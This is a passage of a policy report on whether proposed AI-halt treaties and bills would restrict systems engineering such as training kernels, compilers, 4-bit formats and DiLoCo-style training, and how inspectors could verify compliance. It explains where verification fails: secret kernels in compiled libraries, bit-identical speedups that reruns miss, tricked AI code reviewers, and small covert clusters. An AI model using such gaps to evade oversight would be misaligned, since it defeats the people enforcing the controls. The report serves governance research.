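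The MIRI draft is narrower, restricting improvements to the training of general-purpose AI only if they would significantly raise capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". It keeps the website draft's list of frontier methods, which includes parallelism strategies, but its article on research doesn't use the defined term, so the list has no direct effect there. Both drafts restrict distributed training separately. Under both, officials would sort restricted research into work they ban and work they only monitor, so a kernel could be covered without being illegal.

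Later texts add no detail on efficiency. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues refers readers to the full paper for the treaty's wording. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same proposal, would restrict research that undermines the regime, "such as research increasing general-purpose AI capabilities or advancing distributed training".

Legislators have mostly defined the forbidden system by its abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a US bill on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. A kernel isn't an AI system, so that ban can't cover it. But the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until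 a new agency has rules in place, and the sponsors' summary doesn't specify whether the pause includes software engineering. A British bill is similarly unclear. It would monitor and curtail "precursors" to superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and that word could mean almost anything. Out-Law expects neither bill to become law.

### Six test cases

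The table shows whether four of these wordings cover six pieces of systems work. Under Miotti's treaty, a "yes" has no legal consequence.

| Test case | Website draft | MIRI draft | Miotti | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attention kernel for training | Probably | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Routine compiler release | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| 4-bit training recipe | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
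| Faster matrix-multiplication method | Unclear | Only if the gain is dramatic | Probably | Unclear |
| Local-update training | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 64-bit emulation library | No | Probably not | No | No |

An attention kernel for training improves the efficiency of AI development, so the website draft probably covers it as one of the unnamed "other training methods". A kernel with only a forward pass, like the KernelSeek agent's, is harder to classify. It makes a model cheaper to use, which Article VIII mentions, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so Article II seems to leave it out. Engineers could then freely develop the forward half of a training kernel, and only the backward half would be restricted.

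The website draft sets no minimum gain and applies whatever the work is for. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun once gained 9% by updating PyTorch, so on a literal reading the engineers who made that update did restricted research. So would engineers who updated LLVM for physics programs, if the update happened to make training 0.1% faster. If officials classed such work as banned, publishing or teaching it would be illegal too.

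The MIRI draft counts the operations that chips perform, so a faster matrix-multiplication method like Strassen's would let a developer train more under the cap. Three rounds of Strassen's method remove at most a third of the multiplication arithmetic. A practical version of the 2026 result, with work growing as n^2.25, would save dramatically more. It's unclear whether the draft would restrict that research, because it covers improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" and the mathematician who found the result might never have trained a model. It's also unclear when the restriction would begin, because the draft's test is what research "would" do, and nobody can yet predict that for a theorem with no known practical use.

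**Local-update training.** The website draft restricts "distributed or decentralized training methods" without qualification. Engineers call any training on several chips distributed, so the phrase also covers ordinary data parallelism and ZeRO. The MIRI draft limits the restriction to methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. DiLoCo fits that description even if its developers use it only between declared data centers, because it would work just as well between secret ones. *The Closing Window* goes back to the broader phrase.

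A library that uses the Ozaki scheme to produce 64-bit results from 8-bit multiplications doesn't help anyone train a model. The MIRI draft could still restrict it, because the draft also covers research that would undermine verification, and it lets inspectors limit the numerical precision of chips to tell AI from other work. A chemistry cluster restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would be nearly useless for training. If its users switch to the library, they need the same fast 8-bit arithmetic as an AI company, and the limit no longer separates the two. Dropping the limit would be more sensible than banning the library, but the draft allows either.

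Miotti's treaty has a larger loophole for number formats than any of these. It sets its cap in FLOP, which it defines as 32-bit operations. Most arithmetic in modern training uses 16 bits or fewer, so the cap, read literally, would hardly apply to it.

### Operations or chip time

Several of the verdicts on the MIRI draft depend on the meaning of "computational resources", which the draft doesn't define. FlashAttention and a 4-bit training recipe both save chip time, but they take more arithmetic than the methods they replace to reach the same loss. So they save computational resources if the phrase means chip time, but not if it means operations.

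There is a case for reading the definition as covering operations alone, and a case for including chip time. Scher and colleagues justify the research ban by the falling number of operations needed for a given capability, and in their commentary on the training limits they use "computational resources" for what those limits count. But FLOP is a defined term in the draft, and the drafters would normally have used it if they had meant operations alone. The same article also bans the design of more efficient AI chips. Better chips save time, money and electricity but don't change the number of operations, so banning them makes sense only if chip time matters too.

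The second reading fits the text better, but the word "dramatically" makes the choice less important. The draft gives no number for it, and the closest thing to a benchmark is a passage in the paper about sudden advances, which cites the Transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving in operations. All the systems work since 2019 or 2020 combined has probably produced a 2- to 5-fold saving. Hardly any single kernel, compiler release or number format would therefore qualify under either reading, unless it replaced very old code. Yet the drafters ask in their notes for a ban on anything that could make training more efficient, which is much broader than the article as written.

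Part of the ambiguity would be easy to remove. The draft already counts a run's operations in two ways and uses the higher number. It could also measure a saving in both operations and chip-hours on a fixed chip, and use the larger saving. That would bring kernels and number formats within the definition, but somebody would still have to choose the size of the gain.

### Five ways to draw the line

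A drafter who wanted a clearer boundary could use one of five tests. The table shows which of the six cases each test would restrict, with a twofold cost saving as an example of a size limit.

| Test case | Not mathematically equivalent | Done for AI training | Useful mainly for AI | Saves at least twofold | Loosens a cap on operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the baseline | No |
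| Compiler release | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| 4-bit recipe | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Matrix multiplication | No | No | No | Not with known practical methods | Yes |
| Local updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely |
| Emulation library | No | No | No | No | No |

Exempting mathematically equivalent work is attractive because engineers can often check equivalence with algebra. But the exemption would cover almost everything, even 4-bit training. The worst case is a practical n^2.25 method for matrix multiplication, which could transform AI training and would be exempt because it gives the same answers.

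Purpose is an established test in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful uses, provided that the types and quantities fit those uses, so a chemist who stores many tons of a nerve agent can't plausibly call it a laboratory sample. This check doesn't work for software, because anyone can copy a published file and use it for something else. If a chemist publishes a faster 8-bit multiplication kernel for the Ozaki scheme, an AI company can download it the next day, and the chemist's honest purpose doesn't limit what the company can do with it.

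A legal definition could restrict only work that is specific to AI. This would cover attention kernels and 4-bit training recipes but exempt Fourier libraries and general compiler passes. However, large matrix multiplications take up much of a training run, and their kernels are among the less AI-specific ones. If multiplication takes 60% of the time and attention 20%, making multiplication 1.5 times as fast saves 20% of the run, while doubling the speed of attention saves only 10%. The definition would then exempt the kernel work that saves more time. It would also restrict attention kernels written for models of protein structure, unless they fell under an exemption for particular applications, like the one in the MIRI draft.

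A rule that sets a minimum gain exempts routine maintenance. Its clearest flaw is that small gains multiply. Ten improvements of 10% each make training 2.6 times as fast, yet none of them comes near a twofold limit. Engineers could also split one large improvement into several releases. Even an honest measurement of the gain depends on the baseline, as it did for FlashAttention.

The last test is whether the work lets a developer do more under the cap. It is the closest to the treaty's purpose, and it exempts kernels with good reason, because a cap on operations doesn't become looser when operations run faster. But the MIRI draft also has a chip limit, below which clusters go unmonitored because they are slow, and faster software speeds them up. The test would therefore exempt the work that most weakens that limit. The current text of the MIRI draft, unlike the website draft, also limits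 an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 GB of memory, and shorter number formats let a developer fit a larger model within that. A drafter who tested the effect on every limit would restrict nearly all systems work again.

Both treaty drafts let officials interpret and change the boundary, which makes the drafts less dependent on any one test. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the boundary immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council approves it. That would work for a sudden breakthrough in matrix multiplication, but less well for a steady flow of compiler releases, because officials would have to rule on each one or exempt them as a class.

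### The whitelist of training techniques

The MIRI draft also has a rule that doesn't depend on defining restricted research. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on a whitelist, which the coalition's technical body maintains. The developer submits all the training code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China check the code on site before approving the run in writing. The website draft has no such list. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires developers to submit their code, but the run normally counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days.

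A whitelist forbids a new technique until somebody adds it. How much systems work it stops depends on how detailed its entries are. If an entry is just "attention", every kernel that computes attention is allowed. If the entries name particular versions of programs, a developer needs approval for each update to PyTorch or NVIDIA's libraries. Even then, inspectors who read the submitted code would miss some kernels, because NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS as compiled code and torch.compile generates its kernels when the program runs.

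Number formats are easier to control this way, because the training code has to specify which layers use which format. The whitelist would also obstruct a new 4-bit recipe before it was finished. The full-length tests by Agrusa and colleagues were large enough to need approval as training runs, which an unlisted recipe couldn't get. But kernel engineers usually need only short tests, often on random numbers, and the threshold never applies to these because they don't train a model.

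### What inspectors would notice

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should restrict, and catalogs 28 mechanisms for enforcing whatever boundary it sets. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at declared organizations such as AI companies, and five at the use of known chips. The other three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Many would work for any kind of research, but they differ in how well they would detect a new kernel or number format:

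| Mechanism | New kernel | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training code, with or without a whitelist | Only if reviewers also examine libraries and compiled code | Yes |
| AI review of all code at declared companies | Yes | Yes |
| Rerunning a declared workload and comparing every bit | Usually, if undeclared | Yes, if undeclared |
| Monitoring chips' power and memory use | A change, but not its cause | A change, but not its cause |
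| Testing models for unexplained gains | No | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Only if staff know that the work is restricted | Only if staff know that the work is restricted |

Automated code review is the most promising of these for kernels. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations, so human inspectors wouldn't need to see trade secrets. Scher warns that outsiders would have trouble confirming that the review happens every time, and that the reviewing system might be tricked. The review would also have to cover chip makers and open-source projects, because many important kernels and compilers come from them rather than from AI developers.

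The MIRI draft lets inspectors repeat declared workloads to check that the declarations are true. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's website, shows that the seemingly random differences between runs of a model come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce. An undeclared kernel that adds numbers in a different order would usually change the output bits, and an undeclared number format almost certainly would. But a rerun can't detect a speedup that leaves every bit of the output unchanged, as when Stashuk and colleagues' kernel skips blocks of scores that the model ignores anyway. Training is also harder to repeat than inference, because many kernels add up gradients in whatever order they arrive. And if a company declares its new kernel, the rerun will match, so inspectors would have to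 rely on the legal definition to decide whether to object.

Chip monitoring could reveal the combined effect of systems work. Suppose a company reports a training run of 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and inspectors record 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That means utilization was 50%. If a similar run took 250,000 chip-hours a year earlier, utilization was 40% then, so something in the software or the network has improved. Inspectors couldn't tell from these figures whether the improvement came from a new kernel, a compiler update or fewer breakdowns.

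Testing finished models is a poor way to detect this kind of research. Scher suggests such tests because capabilities shouldn't rise if both training and research are restricted, so an unexplained gain would call for an investigation. But a faster kernel produces the same model sooner, and a 4-bit recipe produces a slightly worse one, so neither would raise suspicion.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective mechanisms against covert projects. The model for whistleblower rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards would probably work less well for kernels, because a project that needs one eight-GPU machine and a coding agent has few people who could report it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that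 size. Inspectors could still stop a covert group from using an unapproved 4-bit recipe on a large monitored cluster, since they would see it in the training code, but they could miss a secret kernel inside a compiled library.

The definition also determines how many people inspectors have to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, or as many as tens of millions of people if the count includes all software engineers and chip company employees. Restricting compilers and general matrix kernels would push the number toward the upper end.

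Most systems engineers would obey a clear law without being watched. Scher's guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. But deterrence works only if engineers can tell whether the law applies to them. An engineer who improves a matrix kernel by 8% can't tell from the phrase "dramatically reduce the computational resources" whether the law covers that work, and under the website draft nearly everyone who maintains PyTorch would have reason to worry.

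## Whether a definition should reach systems engineering

A law could settle the status of kernels, compilers and number formats by naming them as either restricted or exempt. Almost no one has argued in print about which would be better. The published arguments concern algorithmic progress in general, and applying them to systems work takes further reasoning that their authors mostly haven't done. The reasoning about systems work in this section is this report's extension of those arguments, unless it is attributed to someone.

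### Positions in the debate

MIRI's researchers argue for limits on research mainly because algorithmic progress makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues reason that if the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors have to find. They also worry that a sudden advance like the Transformer would give little warning, and that an entirely different kind of AI might need few chips. In a December 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the problem of shrinking clusters may be much worse, because the compute needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year. The threefold figure covers only operations, so it isn't evidence about systems work.

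Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), from the same group, compare several plans for a halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They warn that unmonitored chips are a risk if algorithmic progress continues. However, for a plan that stops the production of new AI chips, they say limits on algorithmic research would be helpful but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades.

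Others stress that limits on hardware won't be enough on their own. An early proposal for a moratorium, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), conceded that compute thresholds may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this on small GPT-2-style models. Adding FlashAttention cut the training time from 106 to 83 minutes for one model and from 484 to 320 minutes for a larger one, but hardly changed the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. By their own formula, FlashAttention therefore has a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. They still list it among the advances that could let AI improve under a freeze on hardware, so in practice they count systems work as progress. They recommend oversight that can understand, anticipate and "potentially" guide algorithmic research,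 which is milder than what MIRI recommends.

The AI Futures Project would regulate the use of chips more than ideas. Its AI 2040 plan, summarized in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent and spreading power more widely. In separate proposals for the United States, the project considers a full pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. It says one of the biggest pitfalls is that human engineers would keep improving inference efficiency. It doesn't propose to ban this work, and points out that companies still couldn't do frontier training.

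### The case for including systems work

The argument for restricting systems work has four premises:

1. A halt is meant to hold AI capabilities down, and cheaper training pushes them up.
2. Cheaper training lets smaller or hidden clusters reach a given capability.
3. Faster training speeds up experiments, and with them all other AI research.
4. Some kernels make new architectures practical.

Under a cap on operations, a faster kernel only gets a company's declared training run to the cap sooner. But the MIRI draft doesn't cap how much people use a finished model, and current reasoning models usually do better when they generate more text before answering. A kernel that halves the cost per token lets a permitted model generate twice as much text for the same price, which may improve its answers without any more training. If the goal is to hold capabilities down, this is a reason to worry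 about inference kernels, which a ban aimed at training would probably miss.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives everybody more performance for a given budget. The performance effect normally keeps the biggest spenders ahead. But if performance has a ceiling, the leaders gain little from further efficiency and smaller developers catch up.

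Law-abiding companies would stay at a legal cap while efficiency gains let more and more covert groups reach it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to build defenses before others catch up, but a halt would shrink that head start.

The objection is that the savings from systems work are bounded. Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 chips by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. Perfect utilization would double the speed, and 4-bit numbers on chips that support them would double it again. Four chips could then do the work of 16, but systems work could not reduce the number further. If learning methods improved threefold every year, the same work would need less than one chip within three years.

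The bound is also firmer under a strict treaty than it is today. The MIRI draft would freeze chip design, so engineers would keep working on the same hardware and eventually run out of improvements. Restricting systems work therefore matters less under such a treaty than under a domestic slowdown in which NVIDIA keeps releasing new chips.

The draft itself contains a partial reply. Scher and colleagues justify the ban on better chips partly because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is easier to hide. Better software has the same effect. If it makes sense to ban a chip that is twice as efficient, it's odd to ignore a program that makes the old chip twice as efficient. The difference is that programmers can't keep making such gains for long on a fixed chip, whereas chip makers can repeat theirs.

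Faster kernels speed up experiments, but how much this matters depends on whether the law allows those experiments. If the law bans research on learning methods, the speedup helps only people who break the ban. If it limits the compute for such research instead, the speedup lets companies do more within the limit. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies should spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. If better software made experiments 1.5 times as fast, that 5% would do the work of 7.5%. The regulator could cancel the gain by cutting the share to 3.3%, but only if someone had measured the speedup.

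It isn't clear how much research as a whole would speed up if experiments ran faster. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much limited compute holds back frontier research, and economists and forecasters have reached different conclusions.

Much of the know-how is also public. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 16 are kernels, number formats, methods of saving memory or forms of parallelism, and 13 of those are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. All 16 are described in published papers. A covert group would have all of them from the start, so a ban would deny it only later improvements. Those could still be useful, since the leading companies have unpublished software and old kernels are poorly suited to new chips.

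Some new architectures depend on new kernels, as Mamba did on its scan kernel, but most kernels only speed up models that people already train. A drafter can also restrict architectures directly, as the MIRI draft does with its whitelist of training techniques. Under that rule, a kernel for an unlisted architecture would be useful only in small experiments and illegal runs.

The whitelist would work less well where a kernel extends what an architecture already on it can do, as FlashAttention did by making longer texts practical. A drafter worried about such cases could limit text length or model size in the whitelist entry without restricting the kernel.

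### The case for leaving it out

Restricting systems work would harm work outside AI. Scher and colleagues hope that their research limits can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if they must be somewhat broad within it. That hope is reasonable for limits on learning methods, attention kernels and 4-bit training recipes, but not for limits on compilers and general matrix kernels, which chemists and engineers also use.

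Cryptography is a useful precedent. Scher and colleagues write that the United States classed cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996, which limited how private companies could develop and use them. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research, calls restrictions on science controversial but worth studying for AI. General compilers and numerical libraries look more like cryptography than like nuclear weapons research, because they have many ordinary users.

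**Cheaper use of permitted models.** Most proposals for a halt would let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues treat this as an incentive for countries to join, since members could keep running AI chips under supervision. If a company serves permitted models on 30,000 chips and its engineers make the software 1.5 times as fast, it could serve the same customers with 20,000 chips and save much of the electricity used by the other 10,000. A ban on inference kernels would prevent such savings for every permitted use, including medicine and science.

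Supporters of a ban could reply that the 10,000 idle chips are dangerous because the company or its government could start training on them immediately if the treaty collapsed. The MIRI draft already addresses this risk by letting its executive council limit the yearly production of AI chips so that nobody builds up spare capacity. The council could lower the limit as software improved. The draft could also exempt inference kernels and restrict only the backward pass, although reinforcement learning uses inference kernels to generate answers.

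Barnett's catalogue shows that enforcement would be uneven. FlashAttention and two other kernel techniques on the list each needed less computing capacity than three H100s. Of the nine methods listed under large-scale parallel training, seven used more than the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft, though two barely exceeded that threshold. The largest used about 480. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing new research on parallelism because they would already be watching the cluster, but they could easily miss a kernel project on a single machine.

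A ban would still stop law-abiding developers such as NVIDIA, Google and the maintainers of PyTorch, who do much of the best work. But these developers pose the least risk, and covert groups could continue. A ban may still be worthwhile for learning methods because the possible gains are so large, but it's much less attractive for systems engineering, where the gains are bounded and an agent can often reproduce them in a few weeks.

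A treaty of this kind relies on the engineers it regulates to report violations. If ordinary software updates counted as violations, thousands of people would break the law by accident, and inspectors would have trouble picking out the serious reports. People who thought the rule on compilers was absurd might also take the rule on training less seriously.

Covering systems engineering also carries a legal risk. In September 2025, Scher and colleagues on the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a paper on the lawsuits that AI regulation could face in the United States, including First Amendment challenges to the classification of research. The courts never settled the question for nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but Scher and colleagues note that it dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court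 could rule. A ban on publishing compiler improvements would be easier to challenge than one on publishing nuclear weapon designs, because the harm is less direct and the ban would affect far more people. Legislators could limit this risk by putting systems work in a separate provision, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest in force.

The case for excluding general kernels and compilers from the definition is stronger as long as the law caps operations and freezes chip design. It weakens if the law caps spending, chip time or a share of a company's compute, because systems work lets developers do more computation within each of these caps. Even then, the regulator can often tighten the cap instead of banning the research.

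### Adjusting the limits instead

One option is to set the limits as if the software were already perfect, so that no ordinary kernel or compiler could weaken them. For the MIRI draft, that means assuming 100% utilization and 4-bit numbers, the shortest format in which anyone has successfully trained a large model. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²⁴ operations in six months instead of two years. To restore the two years, the coalition would have to lower the limit to four H100-equivalents, worth about $125,000 at 2025 prices.

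The drawback is that the rule would apply to many more people from the first day, including universities and small companies, because even a single standard server with eight H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. The assumption could also fail. Practical training in 2 bits would double the speed again, and a usable form of the 2026 matrix-multiplication result would make the calculation useless.

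Another option is to start at 16 chips and tighten the limit on a schedule. If systems work made training 1.35 times as fast every year, the rate that Epoch AI once assumed, the coalition could keep the two-year delay by following the middle column:

| Years into the halt | Limit if only systems work continues | Limit if only learning methods improve, threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 chips | 16 chips |
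| 1 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4, the lowest it needs to go | 0.07 |

The last column gives the number of chips that could match today's result from 10²⁴ operations in two years. A schedule of reductions can deal with systems work, because the limit levels off, but not with learning methods, because inspectors would have to watch single chips within three years. This is the best reason for a law to treat the two differently, even though both make training cheaper. A schedule would still be a burden, because each reduction would force more owners to register or move their chips.

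The coalition could also monitor systems work without banning it. The MIRI draft already has a category of controlled research, and Scher lists ways to supervise it, such as registering research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication. These methods suit a months-long project on 4-bit training but not a compiler that changes every day. For compilers and kernels, it would be simpler to have companies report how long a few standard training jobs take on a fixed chip after each major release. The coalition could then base its schedule on measured speedups instead of a guess.

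The AI Futures Project proposes a different form of monitoring, in which companies would have to publish the code and results of the work that counts toward their safety quota, so that auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the compute set aside for that quota to do capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project's international plan, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, goes further. It includes "total research transparency", which covers publishing the architectures and training methods that frontier data centers use.

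Applying such a rule to kernels would reduce the incentive to develop them and show regulators what is possible. It would also give the code to every covert group, though that would do less harm because so many kernels are already public. MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach and forbids publishing banned research.

The narrowest option is to **restrict only named items**. An engineer can check a list more easily than interpret a general definition. A reasonable list might include:

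- training methods that work over slow connections between sites, such as DiLoCo
- training recipes that use fewer than 8 bits
- kernels written for architectures that aren't on the whitelist

Local-update methods belong on the list because they help people avoid inspection, whether or not they improve efficiency. The 4-bit recipes qualify because they are specific to neural networks and need long test runs that inspectors could see. Kernels for unlisted architectures have the weakest case for inclusion because inspectors would rarely find them.

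A list always lags behind research, because each new method can be added only after it appears, when the paper might already be public. The list would also show covert groups which methods the authorities considered effective. But most of what it missed would be ordinary kernels and compilers, and the coalition could deal with those by tightening the cluster limit.

### Efficiency stored up for the end of a halt

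If engineers keep improving software while the law caps training, improvements might accumulate that developers could use all at once when the cap ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that this leads to rapid progress only if the policy ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up to where they would have been without it. If they resume at the old rate, the policy has only delayed progress. The post says the truth is somewhere between full catch-up and none.

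For a cap on operations, the chips would matter far more than systems work. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents when a cap of 10²⁴ operations disappears. At 50% utilization in 8 bits, three months of training would give about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 770 times the old cap. Systems work could multiply that by four at most, to about 3,100 times the cap, through perfect utilization in 4 bits. Five years of unrestricted research on learning methods, with a threefold gain each year, would multiply the jump by another 243.

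Catching up would also be easier for some kinds of systems work than for others. A developer can install a new kernel and benefit the same day, but many problems in software for very large clusters appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together. AI Impacts makes a similar point about training in general. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a developer who had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Under a cap, nobody would get that practice, so developers would lack some of the knowledge needed for large runs even if the law allowed all systems research.

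If a halt also banned systems work, most of the lost efficiency would be recovered soon after the halt ended. Agents could write many of the missing kernels within weeks. 4-bit training recipes need test runs, so the ban might delay those gains by months.

Controls on chips would do more. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements. As 80,000 Hours describes the plan, chips built after the deal would have kill switches that the rival country controls, and the chips would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Nobody can destroy every copy of a widely copied kernel, but kernels are useless without chips. In the example, destroying three-quarters of the company's chips would offset even the maximum fourfold gain from software.

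AI Impacts also suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of letting it end on a fixed date. With a ceiling on operations, better kernels would let developers reach each new level sooner but not exceed it, so developers could not use all their accumulated efficiency gains at once. This works only if the agreement ends in an orderly way, because if it collapsed, developers could immediately use all their chips and software improvements.

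Much less systems progress would accumulate during a short pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so a domestic pause could hardly last longer. At 1.35-fold a year, systems work over that time would let the same chips do about a third more when training resumed.
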